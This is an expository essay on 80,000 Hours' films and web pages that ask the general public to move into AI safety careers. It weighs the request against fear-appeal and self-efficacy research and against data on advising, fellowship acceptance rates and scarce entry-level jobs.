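# Career change into AI safety as a call to action for the general public

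## What the career request is and who makes it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Several organisations in the field make films, books and websites for the general public, and some of these end by asking the audience to work on the problem. The best known of these organisations is 80,000 Hours, a London non-profit that gives free careers advice.

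In March 2026 it released a film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the current path to superintelligent AI will kill everyone. The film retells the book's fictional scenario. Its presenter, Aric Floyd, reported in 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) feeling more worried at the end of the book than at the start. Floyd added that the film "doesn't end in despair" and that the team had built a web page to help viewers work out what to do next.

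That page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, gives the viewer three options that, in order, form a single path to a job in the field. "Learn more" leads to introductions to AI risk, "Skill up" to resources for building the skills the field needs most, and "Get to work" to openings, with the line "You've got the context and skills. Now find your place in the field." Most of the rest of the page is a sign-up form for a newsletter that also carries job listings, and a long list of references that includes critiques of the book. When 80,000 Hours announced the film on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one commenter praised it but asked for the page to cover action outside AI safety jobs, such as donating.

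A call to action is the part of a message that states what the audience should do next. A career request is a call to action for people to move into work on reducing AI risk. A film on YouTube presents that request to a lay audience, meaning people who do not work in AI, AI policy or AI safety.

Whether such people act depends partly on two beliefs that psychologists distinguish when they study warnings. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out the recommended action, and response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the danger. A bus driver who is sure that more safety researchers would make AI less dangerous, but also sure that nobody would hire them as one, has high response efficacy and low self-efficacy. Petitions often produce the opposite combination, because signing takes a minute but the signer may doubt that it changes anything. Either belief can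 be wrong. A hospital administrator who assumes that the field has no use for administrators may be misinformed, and a computer science graduate who is confident of finding a job in it may be rejected repeatedly.

### 80,000 Hours and its turn to AI

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, and it was called High Impact Careers for about a year, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* page. The organisation explains that its present name is the number of hours in a career of 40 years, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. MacAskill's paper *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* inspired the organisation, according to a note 80,000 Hours published with an interview with Todd.

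The organisation belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good. In its early years, the organisation strongly emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From about 2015 it moved towards recommending direct work in research, advocacy and policy. Its intended users were a narrow group. Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that admitted the non-profit in 2015, identified them as "top graduates" in the title of *80,000 Hours (YC S15) Helps Top Graduates Choose Careers That Matter*, and EA Funds' *80,000 Hours* gives their age as 20 to 35.

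80,000 Hours has written about risks from advanced AI since 2014 and has ranked them as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*. In a 2025 forum post, it narrowed its focus, announcing that its proactive effort would go into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It also believed that there was limited time to influence the outcome before governments and companies settle on laws and norms, and that it was well placed to help more people do so. Older articles and podcasts would stay online, and the job board would still list posts unrelated to AI, with a higher bar for including them. But it said readers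 should expect no new articles on topics unconnected to AGI for the foreseeable future.

The post described the decision as a bet that might not pay off, and it did not tell everyone who wants a high-impact career to work on AI. Some readers still objected. One commenter regretted losing a service that could "meet people where they were", and wanted a separate organisation to do the AI work under its own name. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that a narrower focus might lose part of its traditional audience, but said it could also reach new audiences. Its video programme, which began in the same year, has reached new audiences on a scale nobody at the organisation expected.

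80,000 Hours confirmed the new direction in the strategy it published in May 2026, which focuses on existential-scale problems arising from advanced AI: AI systems that seek power against human wishes, extreme concentration of power, and biological threats that AI makes worse. The organisation calls itself cause-neutral, meaning that it would switch to another problem if it came to think that problem mattered more.

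### The route from viewer to employee

The services range from very open to highly selective. Anyone can watch the films, listen to the podcast or read the website, and Penguin Random House sells a new edition of the career guide. The careers hub, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, links to reviews of particular paths, including technical research, AI policy, information security, computer hardware, advocacy, grantmaking and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people for the field. The job board is also public, while a headhunting team suggests candidates directly to hiring managers.

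Individual advice is harder to get. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, the advisers look for applicants who make social impact one of their main career goals, think analytically about it, already know the basic ideas of the career guide, want to work on the organisation's priority problems, and have "the ability to excel in a challenging career". An automated system reviews applications first, and when the organisation is highly confident in the system's judgement, the decision takes effect without human review. 80,000 Hours tells rejected applicants that a refusal is not a judgement of their prospects, since it may depend on whether an adviser happens to know of a suitable opening. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI uplift for careers* introduced an experimental AI adviser, built on Anthropic's Claude, which anyone can use without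 applying.

The organisation says the route is open to people without technical skills. On its home page, it calls for policymakers, managers, communicators and "specialists of all kinds", and Todd says in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that almost anyone can help in some way. On the same home page, the organisation says its advice is mainly for people with "the security to change paths" and directs everyone else to a separate guide on helping through advocacy, political engagement and donations.

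Other organisations also make the request or provide a step along the same route. The YouTube description of the channel's first film, reproduced in Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, begins its list of next steps with the 80,000 Hours careers hub and job board. Next come a two-hour course from BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, and MATS, a paid programme for people who want to enter alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). The AI Futures Project, whose forecast the film dramatises, recommends MATS. After these careers links, the description offers smaller actions, including a tool from the campaign group ControlAI for writing to American or British representatives in a minute, and advice on preparing one's household. *Jobs*, a listings page for the whole field, makes the career request most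 plainly, saying that a career in AI safety can be among the most impactful ways to contribute and that "many roles don't require technical skills". One of the non-technical posts listed there in 2026, head of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, was for candidates with at least ten years' experience.

A film about AI risk can come with a call to action that doesn't require changing jobs. Viewers of *The AI Doc*, a documentary that reached cinemas in the same month as the 80,000 Hours film, can visit a page of the same name by the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. The page opens with much the same question about what to do now. The Center answers with a policy report and an invitation to join a "Human Movement", which it presents as a way for ordinary people to get a say.

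### Why ask for a career

The May 2026 strategy sets out most of the reasoning. Its first premise is that work takes up a huge fraction of a person's life, so changing the purpose of that work redirects more effort than almost any other change the person could make. Someone who volunteers for an hour a week over a forty-year career gives about 2,000 hours, a fortieth of the time they spend at work. The next premise is that careers differ enormously in how much good they do. Ordinary careers advice seldom compares them on that measure, which leaves room for an organisation that does.

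Two further premises concern AI in particular. The first is that only a few thousand people work on the problem, compared with millions on more conventional social issues. Because of diminishing returns, a newcomer to such a small field can take on important work that would otherwise go undone, whereas in a crowded field others have already taken the most valuable tasks. The second is that the laws, norms and institutions around AI are still forming, so people who arrive now can shape them.

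The strategy's last premise is that career impact in the most important areas is "heavy-tailed", which means that a small minority of people accounts for a large share of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of every thousand people who change career do half the good done by the whole group. An adviser with time for a hundred conversations should then spend most of that time looking for those ten. 80,000 Hours lists this premise among its strategic assumptions, and it explains much of the organisation's selectiveness.

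These premises support appeals to different audiences. The calculation about working hours applies equally to plumbers and physicists, so it suits a film that anyone may watch. The heavy tail in people's contributions is a reason to search for a few unusual people and accept that most others will contribute little by this route. The field's small size is a reason to join it, but a field of a few thousand workers also has few vacancies in any given year.

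If AGI arrives in 2030, a person who changed jobs at the start of 2026 would have had about 8,000 working hours before then, a tenth of the 80,000 in the organisation's name, and would have used some of them to retrain. According to the strategy, careers remain a strong way to have an impact even if AI takes over AI research within a few years. That may be right for someone who can start useful work at once, but it is much less obvious for someone who needs a degree first.

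### The intended audience and the actual one

The organisation's strategy targets English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are "unusually high in ability" and open to thinking about doing good impartially, on a large scale and with a concern for the truth. The organisation expects younger people to be more willing to change careers and do unusual things, while older people can often contribute sooner. According to a note at the end, the website, job board and video programmes cost almost nothing per additional user, so serving people outside the target audience adds little expense.

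This approach makes sense for the organisation. Each advising call takes an hour of an adviser's time, so 80,000 Hours rations calls, while a film costs the same whether ten thousand people watch it or ten million. But this calculation covers only the organisation's own time and money. It omits any effect that a film about extinction has on viewers who then find they can't do what it recommends.

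The channel addresses such viewers. Floyd tells them on 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* that "AI is now everyone's problem". When the first film came out in July 2025, the organisation wrote in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it was time for "the broader public" to enter the conversation, whether or not they were considering a career in the field. The post ends by recommending the careers hub.

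80,000 Hours acknowledged the gap in a December 2025 retrospective on its first two films. The first had drawn 8.9 million views, where the team had hoped for 50,000 at most, and its viewers were "much less selected for being in our target audience" than readers of the website. The team estimated that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading, and judged the films worthwhile even at the low end because they cost so little per hour watched. It had no good data on who was watching or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but was not sure what they should do. Three months later it released the film about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which ended with the options "Learn more", "Skill up" and "Get to work".

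A request designed for a small, selected group thus reaches millions of people outside it. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours concedes that most people cannot switch to working on the problem full time. How many could, if they tried? What can a viewer without technical skills learn from a careers page about who is wanted? And does being asked to change career make that viewer feel more able to help, or less?

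## What theories of fear and efficacy predict

Researchers have studied frightening messages, which they call fear appeals, for about seventy years, mostly in campaigns about smoking, AIDS and other threats to health. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) defines a fear appeal as a message that scares its audience with a threat that will affect people who do not follow its recommendation. A film about AI that ends by asking viewers to change careers only partly fits this definition. It presents a threat and recommends an action, but if superintelligent AI killed everyone, the viewers who had changed careers would die too. Theories developed through research on sunscreen and condom use therefore need some adjustment before they apply to such a film.

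### Protection motivation theory

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain how fear appeals affect what people think and then do. According to the theory, a person who learns of a threat appraises both the threat and the means of coping with it (Balla and Hagger, 2024, *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*).

In the threat appraisal, people judge how bad the harm would be (severity), how likely they are to suffer it (susceptibility), and what they gain by carrying on as before. A smoker weighs lung cancer against the pleasure of cigarettes. In the coping appraisal, they judge the action's response efficacy, their own self-efficacy (which Rogers added to the theory in 1983) and the response cost, meaning the money, time or status they would give up or the risk they would take. The result is "protection motivation", roughly an intention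 to act. Severity, susceptibility and both kinds of efficacy strengthen it, while response cost and the rewards of carrying on weaken it.

People can also deal with the fear instead of the threat, through distraction, avoidance or denial, which brings relief but does not reduce the danger. Balla and Hagger found that few studies of the theory had measured such reactions, so there is little evidence on whether viewers of a frightening film will put the subject out of their minds, which is one of the main worries about such a film.

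Response cost matters more for a career change than for most of the actions in this research. Using sunscreen or condoms, or getting vaccinated, takes little money or effort. Changing career may require a new degree, a lower salary, a move to another city, the loss of seniority and pension rights, and months of applications with no certain result. Staying in a current job also has large rewards, including a steady income and work the person already does well. The person who changes career bears all of these losses but shares any reduction in the danger with everyone alive. A viewer may therefore reasonably decline to become a safety researcher, even while firmly believing that more of them would help.

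### The extended parallel process model

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, criticised Rogers's theory for not explaining what happens when fear appeals fail. In 1992 Witte proposed an alternative, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. It builds on an older distinction between danger control (acting to reduce the threat) and fear control (managing one's own fear).

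*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains the model's two steps with examples. People first appraise the threat, and if it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. In 1988, for instance, American health authorities urged most households to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded because they thought their own homes were safe.

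If the threat seems serious, people then judge the recommended action. Those with high perceived efficacy, who believe that the action works and that they can do it, act on the danger (danger control). Those who doubt either point manage their fear instead (fear control), by avoiding thoughts of the threat, dismissing the message as exaggerated, or getting angry at what they see as manipulation. The greater the perceived threat, the stronger either reaction is. Witte calls the point where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy the "critical point". More frightening messages persuade more people until they reach that point, after which more fear produces more denial.

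Witte also proposed a formula for predicting which way a person will turn:

discriminating value = standardised perceived efficacy − standardised perceived threat

A positive value predicts danger control, and a negative value predicts fear control. Witte tried the formula in two pilot studies, in which 40 and 146 students read a message about AIDS and condoms. In the smaller study, students with positive values had more favourable attitudes to condoms, but the difference in intentions to use condoms was not statistically significant. Witte called the results preliminary.

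The formula can rank viewers against one another, but it can't measure what share of an audience a film has pushed into denial. Standardising sets the average of each score to zero, so roughly half of any sample will usually have a positive value, however frightened the sample is as a whole. The pilot studies split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67.

The formula also has no term for the drawbacks of the recommended action. *Advancing the extended parallel process model through the inclusion of response cost* (2014) reports a survey of 502 college students in which adding measures of the drawbacks of condoms improved the model's predictions. The drawbacks of leaving a profession are almost certainly large enough to matter too.

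### Two viewers of the same film

Suppose a 24-year-old machine-learning graduate and a 50-year-old nurse with dependants watch the same film about AI and extinction, which ends by asking viewers to work on the problem. The ratings below are invented and run from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

| | Graduate | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the threat | 7 | 7 |
| Susceptibility to it | 5 | 5 |
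| Response efficacy of a career change | 6 | 5 |
| Self-efficacy for a career change | 7 | 1 |
| Response cost | 2 | 7 |

Both viewers take the danger equally seriously, with a total threat score of 12. The graduate's efficacy score is 13, so her discriminating value is +1 and Witte's model predicts that she will act. The nurse's efficacy score is 6, which gives him a value of −6. The model predicts that he will stop thinking about the film, decide that it exaggerates, or resent it. (These are raw totals, which Witte also used in a worked example; a real study would standardise them.)

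Rogers's theory predicts a milder reaction from the nurse. If we arbitrarily let each point of cost cancel one point of efficacy, the graduate's coping score is 11 and the nurse's is −1. The nurse should therefore have little motivation to change career, but these scores don't imply that he will go into denial. People turn down expensive and unsuitable proposals every day without getting upset. If the nurse calmly declines, little is lost, because he was unlikely to change career anyway. But if he refuses to think about AI at all, he may also ignore it when he votes.

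A film-maker could change some of these ratings. A more frightening film that raised susceptibility from 5 to 7 would lower the graduate's value to −1, past the critical point. A convincing portrait of a former nurse who now manages operations at a safety organisation might raise the nurse's self-efficacy from 1 to 4 and his value to −3, though his cost rating would stay the same. Asking him to write to his political representative instead of changing career would cut the cost rating to 1 and raise his self-efficacy to 7. But if he rated the response efficacy of a letter at only 2, his value would again be −3.

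### How well the model holds up

The model is popular, but its individual claims have weak support. Witte restated it in 1998 as twelve propositions. Rohl (2023), in a thesis on fear appeals, reviews them using a 2012 review by the communication researcher Lucy Popova. Popova examined 29 studies that had tested at least one of the twelve and found strong support for none. The results for most were mixed, and researchers had barely tested six.

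The two-viewer example relies on several of the weak propositions. One is that a greater threat drives people with low efficacy to do the opposite of what the message recommends. Some studies found this effect, but in another study, people with low efficacy reacted the same way whether they saw the threat as high or low. The graduate's retreat from a more frightening film depends on the proposition that, among people with moderate efficacy, acceptance of a message rises with the threat and then falls. Two meta-analyses found no sign of this pattern.

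Witte also changed the account of fear control. In the original model, low efficacy triggers it. After finding only partial support for this, Witte proposed in 1998 that fear leads directly to rejection of the message, whatever people believe about efficacy. If the revised version is right, raising the nurse's confidence could make him more likely to act without making him less likely to reject the message. The evidence for this is also mixed, since several studies found that people with higher efficacy reacted less defensively.

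Defenders of the model can reply that many of its claims have been inadequately tested, not disproved. According to *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot*, as few as six studies in nearly seventy years of research had varied threat and efficacy independently, randomly assigned people to conditions and measured behaviour. Ethics explains part of this gap, since few researchers want to tell people that condoms don't work. *Fear appeals and persuasion*, a later review by Maloney, Lapinski and Witte, also presents the theory as a framework for designing messages. The theory's main advice is to accompany a threat with an effective action that the audience can take, and a designer can follow this advice even if half of the twelve propositions turn out to be false.

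That reply does not deal with the special features of a film about extinction, one of which is that the threat is death. *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model* describes an experiment in which the model predicted how people would respond to threats of arrest or serious injury. When the threat was death, a better predictor was how much people's sense of themselves was involved in the behaviour. If the same holds for AI, the graduate may respond to the film mainly because she already thinks of herself as an AI researcher.

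Experts also disagree about the danger of AI. Witte counted students' calling the AIDS message "exaggerated" or "overblown" as a sign of fear control, which is reasonable for a disease whose effects were well known. But a viewer who says the same of a film in which AI kills everyone may have considered the argument and found it weak. A study using Witte's questions would classify this viewer as in denial.

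Under the rival stage model, as Rohl describes it, frightened people study a message closely, looking for flaws in the evidence for the threat. If they find none, their bias reverses and they look for reasons to believe in the recommended action, which only has to seem plausible. On this view, the risk is that the nurse will overrate his chances and resign from his job. Few studies have tested the stage model, but it suggests that a frightening request to change careers could move too many people as well as too few.

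### Where self-efficacy comes from

The models of fear explain what happens when a viewer has high or low self-efficacy, but they explain less about how a message could change it. The standard account comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued in *Self-efficacy* (1977) that telling people an action works does not influence their behaviour if they seriously doubt they can perform it. He also pointed out that people may be confident about easy tasks but not hard ones. The nurse may be sure that he could subscribe to the 80,000 Hours newsletter and finish an introductory course, but equally sure that no AI organisation would hire him. A survey question about whether he feels "able to help" would not capture this difference.

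Bandura traced self-efficacy to four sources, the most powerful of which is mastery, or a person's own record of success. Success raises confidence and repeated failure lowers it, particularly when the failures come early. A short course with exercises or a volunteer project can give people this experience of success, but a film can't. A job application can do so only if it goes well, and for many applicants it doesn't. The research behind the theory largely concerned people in treatment for phobias, who could learn that an animal was harmless by repeatedly approaching it. People who repeatedly apply for scarce jobs may instead learn that the jobs are as hard to get as they feared.

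People also gain confidence from seeing others succeed. The effect is greater when those people resemble the observer, when they struggle before succeeding, and when several different kinds of people succeed at the same thing. Anxious observers tend to discount an expert's effortless performance because they think experts have special abilities. An interview with a brilliant young researcher might therefore encourage the graduate but not the nurse. He would probably learn more from a former ward manager who had applied for a year before finding a post.

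The third source, persuasion, is the easiest to supply and one of the weakest. The line on the 80,000 Hours page telling viewers that they have "the context and skills" is almost pure persuasion. Bandura thought persuasion could help people who also received practical aids, because it made them try harder. But he warned that raising expectations without arranging the conditions for success would probably lead to failures that discredit the persuaders and further reduce self-efficacy. The page's learning resources are practical aids if they help the viewers who use them make progress.

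Finally, people judge their abilities partly from their bodily state, and those who feel tense and agitated expect to do worse. If a film spends most of its length on human extinction and then asks viewers to change careers, many of them are likely to be at their most anxious when they hear the request. A calmer follow-up a few days later, perhaps by email, would avoid this problem but reach fewer people.

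A request to change careers at the end of a film therefore offers mainly persuasion. The film can also show people who have made the change, if the film-makers choose them with the audience in mind. It can suggest ways to gain mastery, but viewers have to do that themselves after the film ends.

### Acting together and acting through others

Even a viewer who is fully confident in their own abilities may expect the wider effort to fail. Bandura observed in *Exercise of Human Agency Through Collective Efficacy* that people can achieve many of the outcomes they want only by working together. Collective efficacy is a group's shared belief in its power to produce the result it wants. It is more than the sum of the members' confidence in themselves, because a group's success also depends on how well its members coordinate. The graduate may expect to find a job in AI safety and do good research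 there, but also expect competition between AI companies to make that research irrelevant.

A career request may leave that second expectation unchanged, because it concerns one person's job and gives the graduate no information about what anyone else will do. The argument from the field's small size could even lower collective efficacy, if viewers conclude that such a small group has no chance of succeeding.

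Career requests can also address collective efficacy. According to *Organizational Behavior*, a page on Bandura's website, beliefs about individual and collective efficacy have similar sources, so a film could build collective efficacy by showing what people in the field have already achieved together, or how an earlier movement of similar size succeeded. The Center for Humane Technology's invitation to join a "Human Movement" appeals to collective efficacy more directly than a list of vacancies does, although an invitation alone is not evidence that the movement will succeed.

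Most people have little direct control over what AI companies and governments do. *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (Bandura, 2018) describes "proxy agency", in which people influence others who have the resources, knowledge and means to act on their behalf, for example by writing to a legislator or donating to a research group. Witte's model doesn't fit such actions well. Witte classes angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as fear control, along with pretending that the reactor isn't there, but protest can also get those in charge to reduce the danger. Bandura's account seems the better guide to AI, where the nurse's most effective contribution may well be political.

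### Rival predictions

These theories support at least four predictions about how a career request affects a viewer like the nurse.

The most hopeful prediction is that the request raises both kinds of efficacy, because it shows that useful work exists. Before the request, the nurse may assume that nobody can do anything about AI. Courses, vacancies and salaries are evidence that people can, and non-technical posts suggest that some of the work might suit him. Witte argued that people who face a dreadful hazard want this kind of information, citing an opinion poll near two French nuclear power stations. In the poll, 11 per cent of respondents wanted to know about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. When a message gives no information about efficacy, people fall back on their past experience and existing beliefs,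 which are unlikely to be encouraging for a problem as unfamiliar as superintelligent AI.

The request may instead lower his efficacy by turning a vague sense that he can't help into a list of specific jobs he can't get. Bigsby and Albarracín distinguish messages that leave out efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it, and explain why the second kind might backfire. A viewer who follows the link and finds a job that requires ten years' experience could easily take the request as casting doubt on his abilities, even though no organisation intends that.

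Both effects could also occur at once. After reading the request, the nurse may believe more strongly that someone can fix the problem and less strongly that he can. Suppose he first rated both response efficacy and self-efficacy at 3, and the request changed them to the 5 and 1 in the table. His total efficacy score would stay at 6, so a researcher who added the two ratings, as Witte's formula does, would conclude that the request had no effect on him, even though both beliefs had changed considerably. A useful test therefore has to measure them separately. It may also matter which of the two rises. In Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis, information about response efficacy made fear appeals more effective, while information about self-efficacy did not. That would favour the career request, except that the actions they use as examples, such as getting a tetanus vaccination and choosing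 secure passwords, are ones almost everyone can take.

The last possibility is that the nurse leaves the matter to the experts. He accepts that the danger is real and is relieved to learn that clever people are working on it. A researcher who looked only at his behaviour might mistake this for denial, since he does nothing in either case. Unlike a viewer in denial, who avoids the subject or disputes the film, he can agree with all of it and willingly watch another. His trust falls short of proxy agency, which requires people to influence those who act for them. He could still come to support the experts through donations, votes or backing for regulation if he learned from the film what they need from the public.

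Almost all of these theories predict that the graduate is likely to respond well to the request. They differ mostly in what they predict for the nurse. The effect on a whole audience therefore depends heavily on how many viewers are in each person's position.

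## How many people can act on the advice

80,000 Hours does not know how many of its viewers resemble the graduate and how many resemble the nurse. But it publishes how many people visit its website, ask for advice and find positions, and other organisations report how many people they train and hire. These figures give a rough idea of the share of people who go on from each stage to the next.

### From a website visit to a job

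The longest run of figures comes from a review that 80,000 Hours published of its work from 2023 to mid-2025.

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3,451,562 | 6,610,707 |
| Applications for advice | 909 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 1,820 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 961,519 |

Applications for advice grew more than tenfold in four years, but calls grew less than fivefold. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, a ratio of 14 per cent, but this is not the share of applicants it accepted. Some calls may have been second conversations with the same person, and the organisation has also started inviting promising people to calls itself. Both would make the true acceptance rate lower than 14 per cent, while accepted applicants who never booked a call would make it higher.

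80,000 Hours knows of 142 placements through its job board in 2024, meaning cases where someone got a job or other position, and thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, or 426. That is one placement for every 2,300 to 6,800 clicks. A serious applicant's chances are much better than that, because one job-seeker may click on fifty vacancies and many people click out of curiosity. But the 142 include volunteer projects and grants, and the board also lists work on global health, climate change and animal welfare, so only some of the placements were paid jobs in AI safety.

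According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), a later survey of 91 employers found about 181 new placements. These may have been made over more than one year, so they don't show that placements have risen. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, job-board applicants made up about 21 per cent of the top candidates, so the board does reach people employers want. The board also sent employers more weak candidates than in 2024.

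*80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (De Santis, 2026) reports that the organisation's headhunters have a database of more than 16,000 people and have helped place more than 40 since 2025. In one recent quarter they ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. A search used to take two to five hours of staff time, but automation had cut that to as little as five minutes by mid-2025. At that time, 80,000 Hours reported that the main limit on the service was the number of suitable roles.

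### The audience of a film

The people in these figures had at least visited a careers website. Most of the 8.9 million views of the AI 2027 film, the first in the series, probably came from people who had not. The film cost about $50,000 plus some 450 hours of staff time, a total that 80,000 Hours values at roughly $160,000, or less than two cents a view. Viewers watched for 1.4 million hours, an average of between nine and ten minutes per view of the 34-minute film. The film cost about $34 for the equivalent of an hour's reading, even if an hour of viewing is worth only a three-hundredth of an hour of reading, the team's most pessimistic value. 80,000 Hours announced that the film had passed 10 million views by March 2026.

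Nobody knows how many careers it changed, because the team lacks good data on its viewers and what they do afterwards. When a commenter asked about the team's goals and how it would measure success, the team replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure and so did not know how much impact the films were having.

### Viewing time or action

People who fund and make such films disagree about how to judge them. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen, in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a unit for comparing AI safety videos by what they achieve per dollar, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for health charities:

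quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The last three terms are weights that each rater chooses. The audience weight is 1 for a random sample of humanity and rises for viewers who are influential, very intelligent or at a turning point in their careers. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys something important, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, according to how closely the message matches the one the rater most wants to spread. In Abramovitch and Chen's example, a rater who most wants people to enter AI safety careers gives a weight of 0.5 to a film calling for a pause in AI development.

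By their estimates, a good channel produces 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar would buy about 10 ordinary minutes if spent on paying people the average global wage to watch, and about 8 if spent on a Super Bowl advertisement.

The results depend heavily on the weights. One creator, whose YouTube videos had an overall quality score of 0.2, recalculated it as 2.7. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high weight after asking about fifty people to name AI safety YouTubers. Nearly all named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety at least partly because of Miles's videos. But Abramovitch mostly asked people at gatherings in San Francisco, many of them already close to the field, so their answers are weak evidence about the millions of viewers who never got involved in it.

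Critics also object to counting minutes because the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters less than the first, and watching does not reduce the danger unless the viewer then acts. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video solely to get viewers to email their political representatives, which it said takes 17 seconds. The video had 80,000 views or fewer and led to more than 2,000 emails, at least one for every forty views. A more expensive animated film that promoted the same emailing tool drew 1.4 million views but, according to people involved, far fewer emails.

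In July 2026 the founder of Lens Academy, which trains newcomers to AI safety, sided with the critics in *Stop Chasing Views*, telling creators, "Don't measure views; measure behavior." The founder suggested counting monthly clicks on links that lead to useful action, but advised against replacing a demanding request with an easy one just because more people would click on it. The essay also distinguishes viewers who could switch to a full-time career in AI safety from those who could help only by talking to others, campaigning or donating.

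Abramovitch replied to such criticism by asking when anyone had last taken action because of a video of a minute or less. On this view, watching for a long time is a rough sign of the engagement that leads to a career change or a letter to the government. Career changes are also slow, so someone who watches a film at 19 may enter the field at 24, long after the film's clicks have stopped being tracked.

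The critics have the better case when the request is for a career change. Viewing time can't show how many people are able to act, because setting the audience weight already requires a guess at that number. Clicks are better evidence, but still much weaker than actual career changes. A convincing study would track people for a year or two after they clicked through to the careers pages and find out what jobs they had.

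### Places in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time in AI safety that year, 600 on technical research and 500 on other work. The author's estimate for 2022 was 400. One reader thought the 2025 figure was significantly too low because it omitted dozens of organisations, and 80,000 Hours puts the number at a few thousand. If the author's two estimates are right, the field adds about 230 posts a year, plus vacancies left by people who leave. If the true figures are three times as high, it adds about 700 posts a year.

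Many more people than that are already preparing to join. Researchers usually enter the field through a fellowship, a selective, fixed-term training programme that often leads to a first job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of writing on the subject, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of them, accepts about 3 per cent and says similar programmes accept between 1 and 5 per cent. Pivotal has had 129 alumni in seven cohorts, and Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

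MATS, the research fellowship that the AI 2027 film's description recommends, has published the most detailed account of a selection round. Its acceptance rate fell from a third in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The table shows the figures for summer 2026 from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

| Research track | Applied | Reached final stage | Received offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
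|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 126 | 5.7 |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows overlap, and some of the 17 people in the policy row may have been accepted for empirical work. A language model first screened out 212 applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second stage, a language model graded the applications on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and another 1,187 were removed. Mentors then considered the remaining 804 applicants and ranked 189 whom they would take. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

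A low acceptance rate does not mean that nearly everyone who tries will fail. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, which encourages people to apply, says that an individual's chances may be well above the average. People can also apply more than once. Someone with a 3.5 per cent chance at each of ten programmes would have a 30 per cent chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. But the decisions are related because the programmes look for similar qualities, so a strong applicant may receive several offers and a weak one none.

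Jobs are also hard to get. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. On 17 June 2026, eight AI safety organisations that publish machine-readable listings had a total of 69 vacancies. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), four of these jobs, about 6 per cent, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum length of experience, and the median was four years. The true share of early-career jobs may be higher, because nearly half of the vacancies had no clear sign of seniority and some of those could suit a beginner. Still, a viewer who followed the film's links that day would have found very few jobs there that were clearly open to newcomers.

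### The shortage of supervisors

Places are scarce partly because technical organisations have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, as MATS found when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can train only a handful of juniors properly, so an organisation with money for ten more staff may hire only two, and choose people who can set their own direction and do useful work immediately. MATS's own programme needs about 100 mentors for some 120 fellows.

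This shortage also leads employers to rely most on the word of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate, because a bad hire takes up time that senior researchers don't have. Fellowships help because a mentor can watch a fellow work for months. A capable viewer who comes to the field through YouTube has no such reference.

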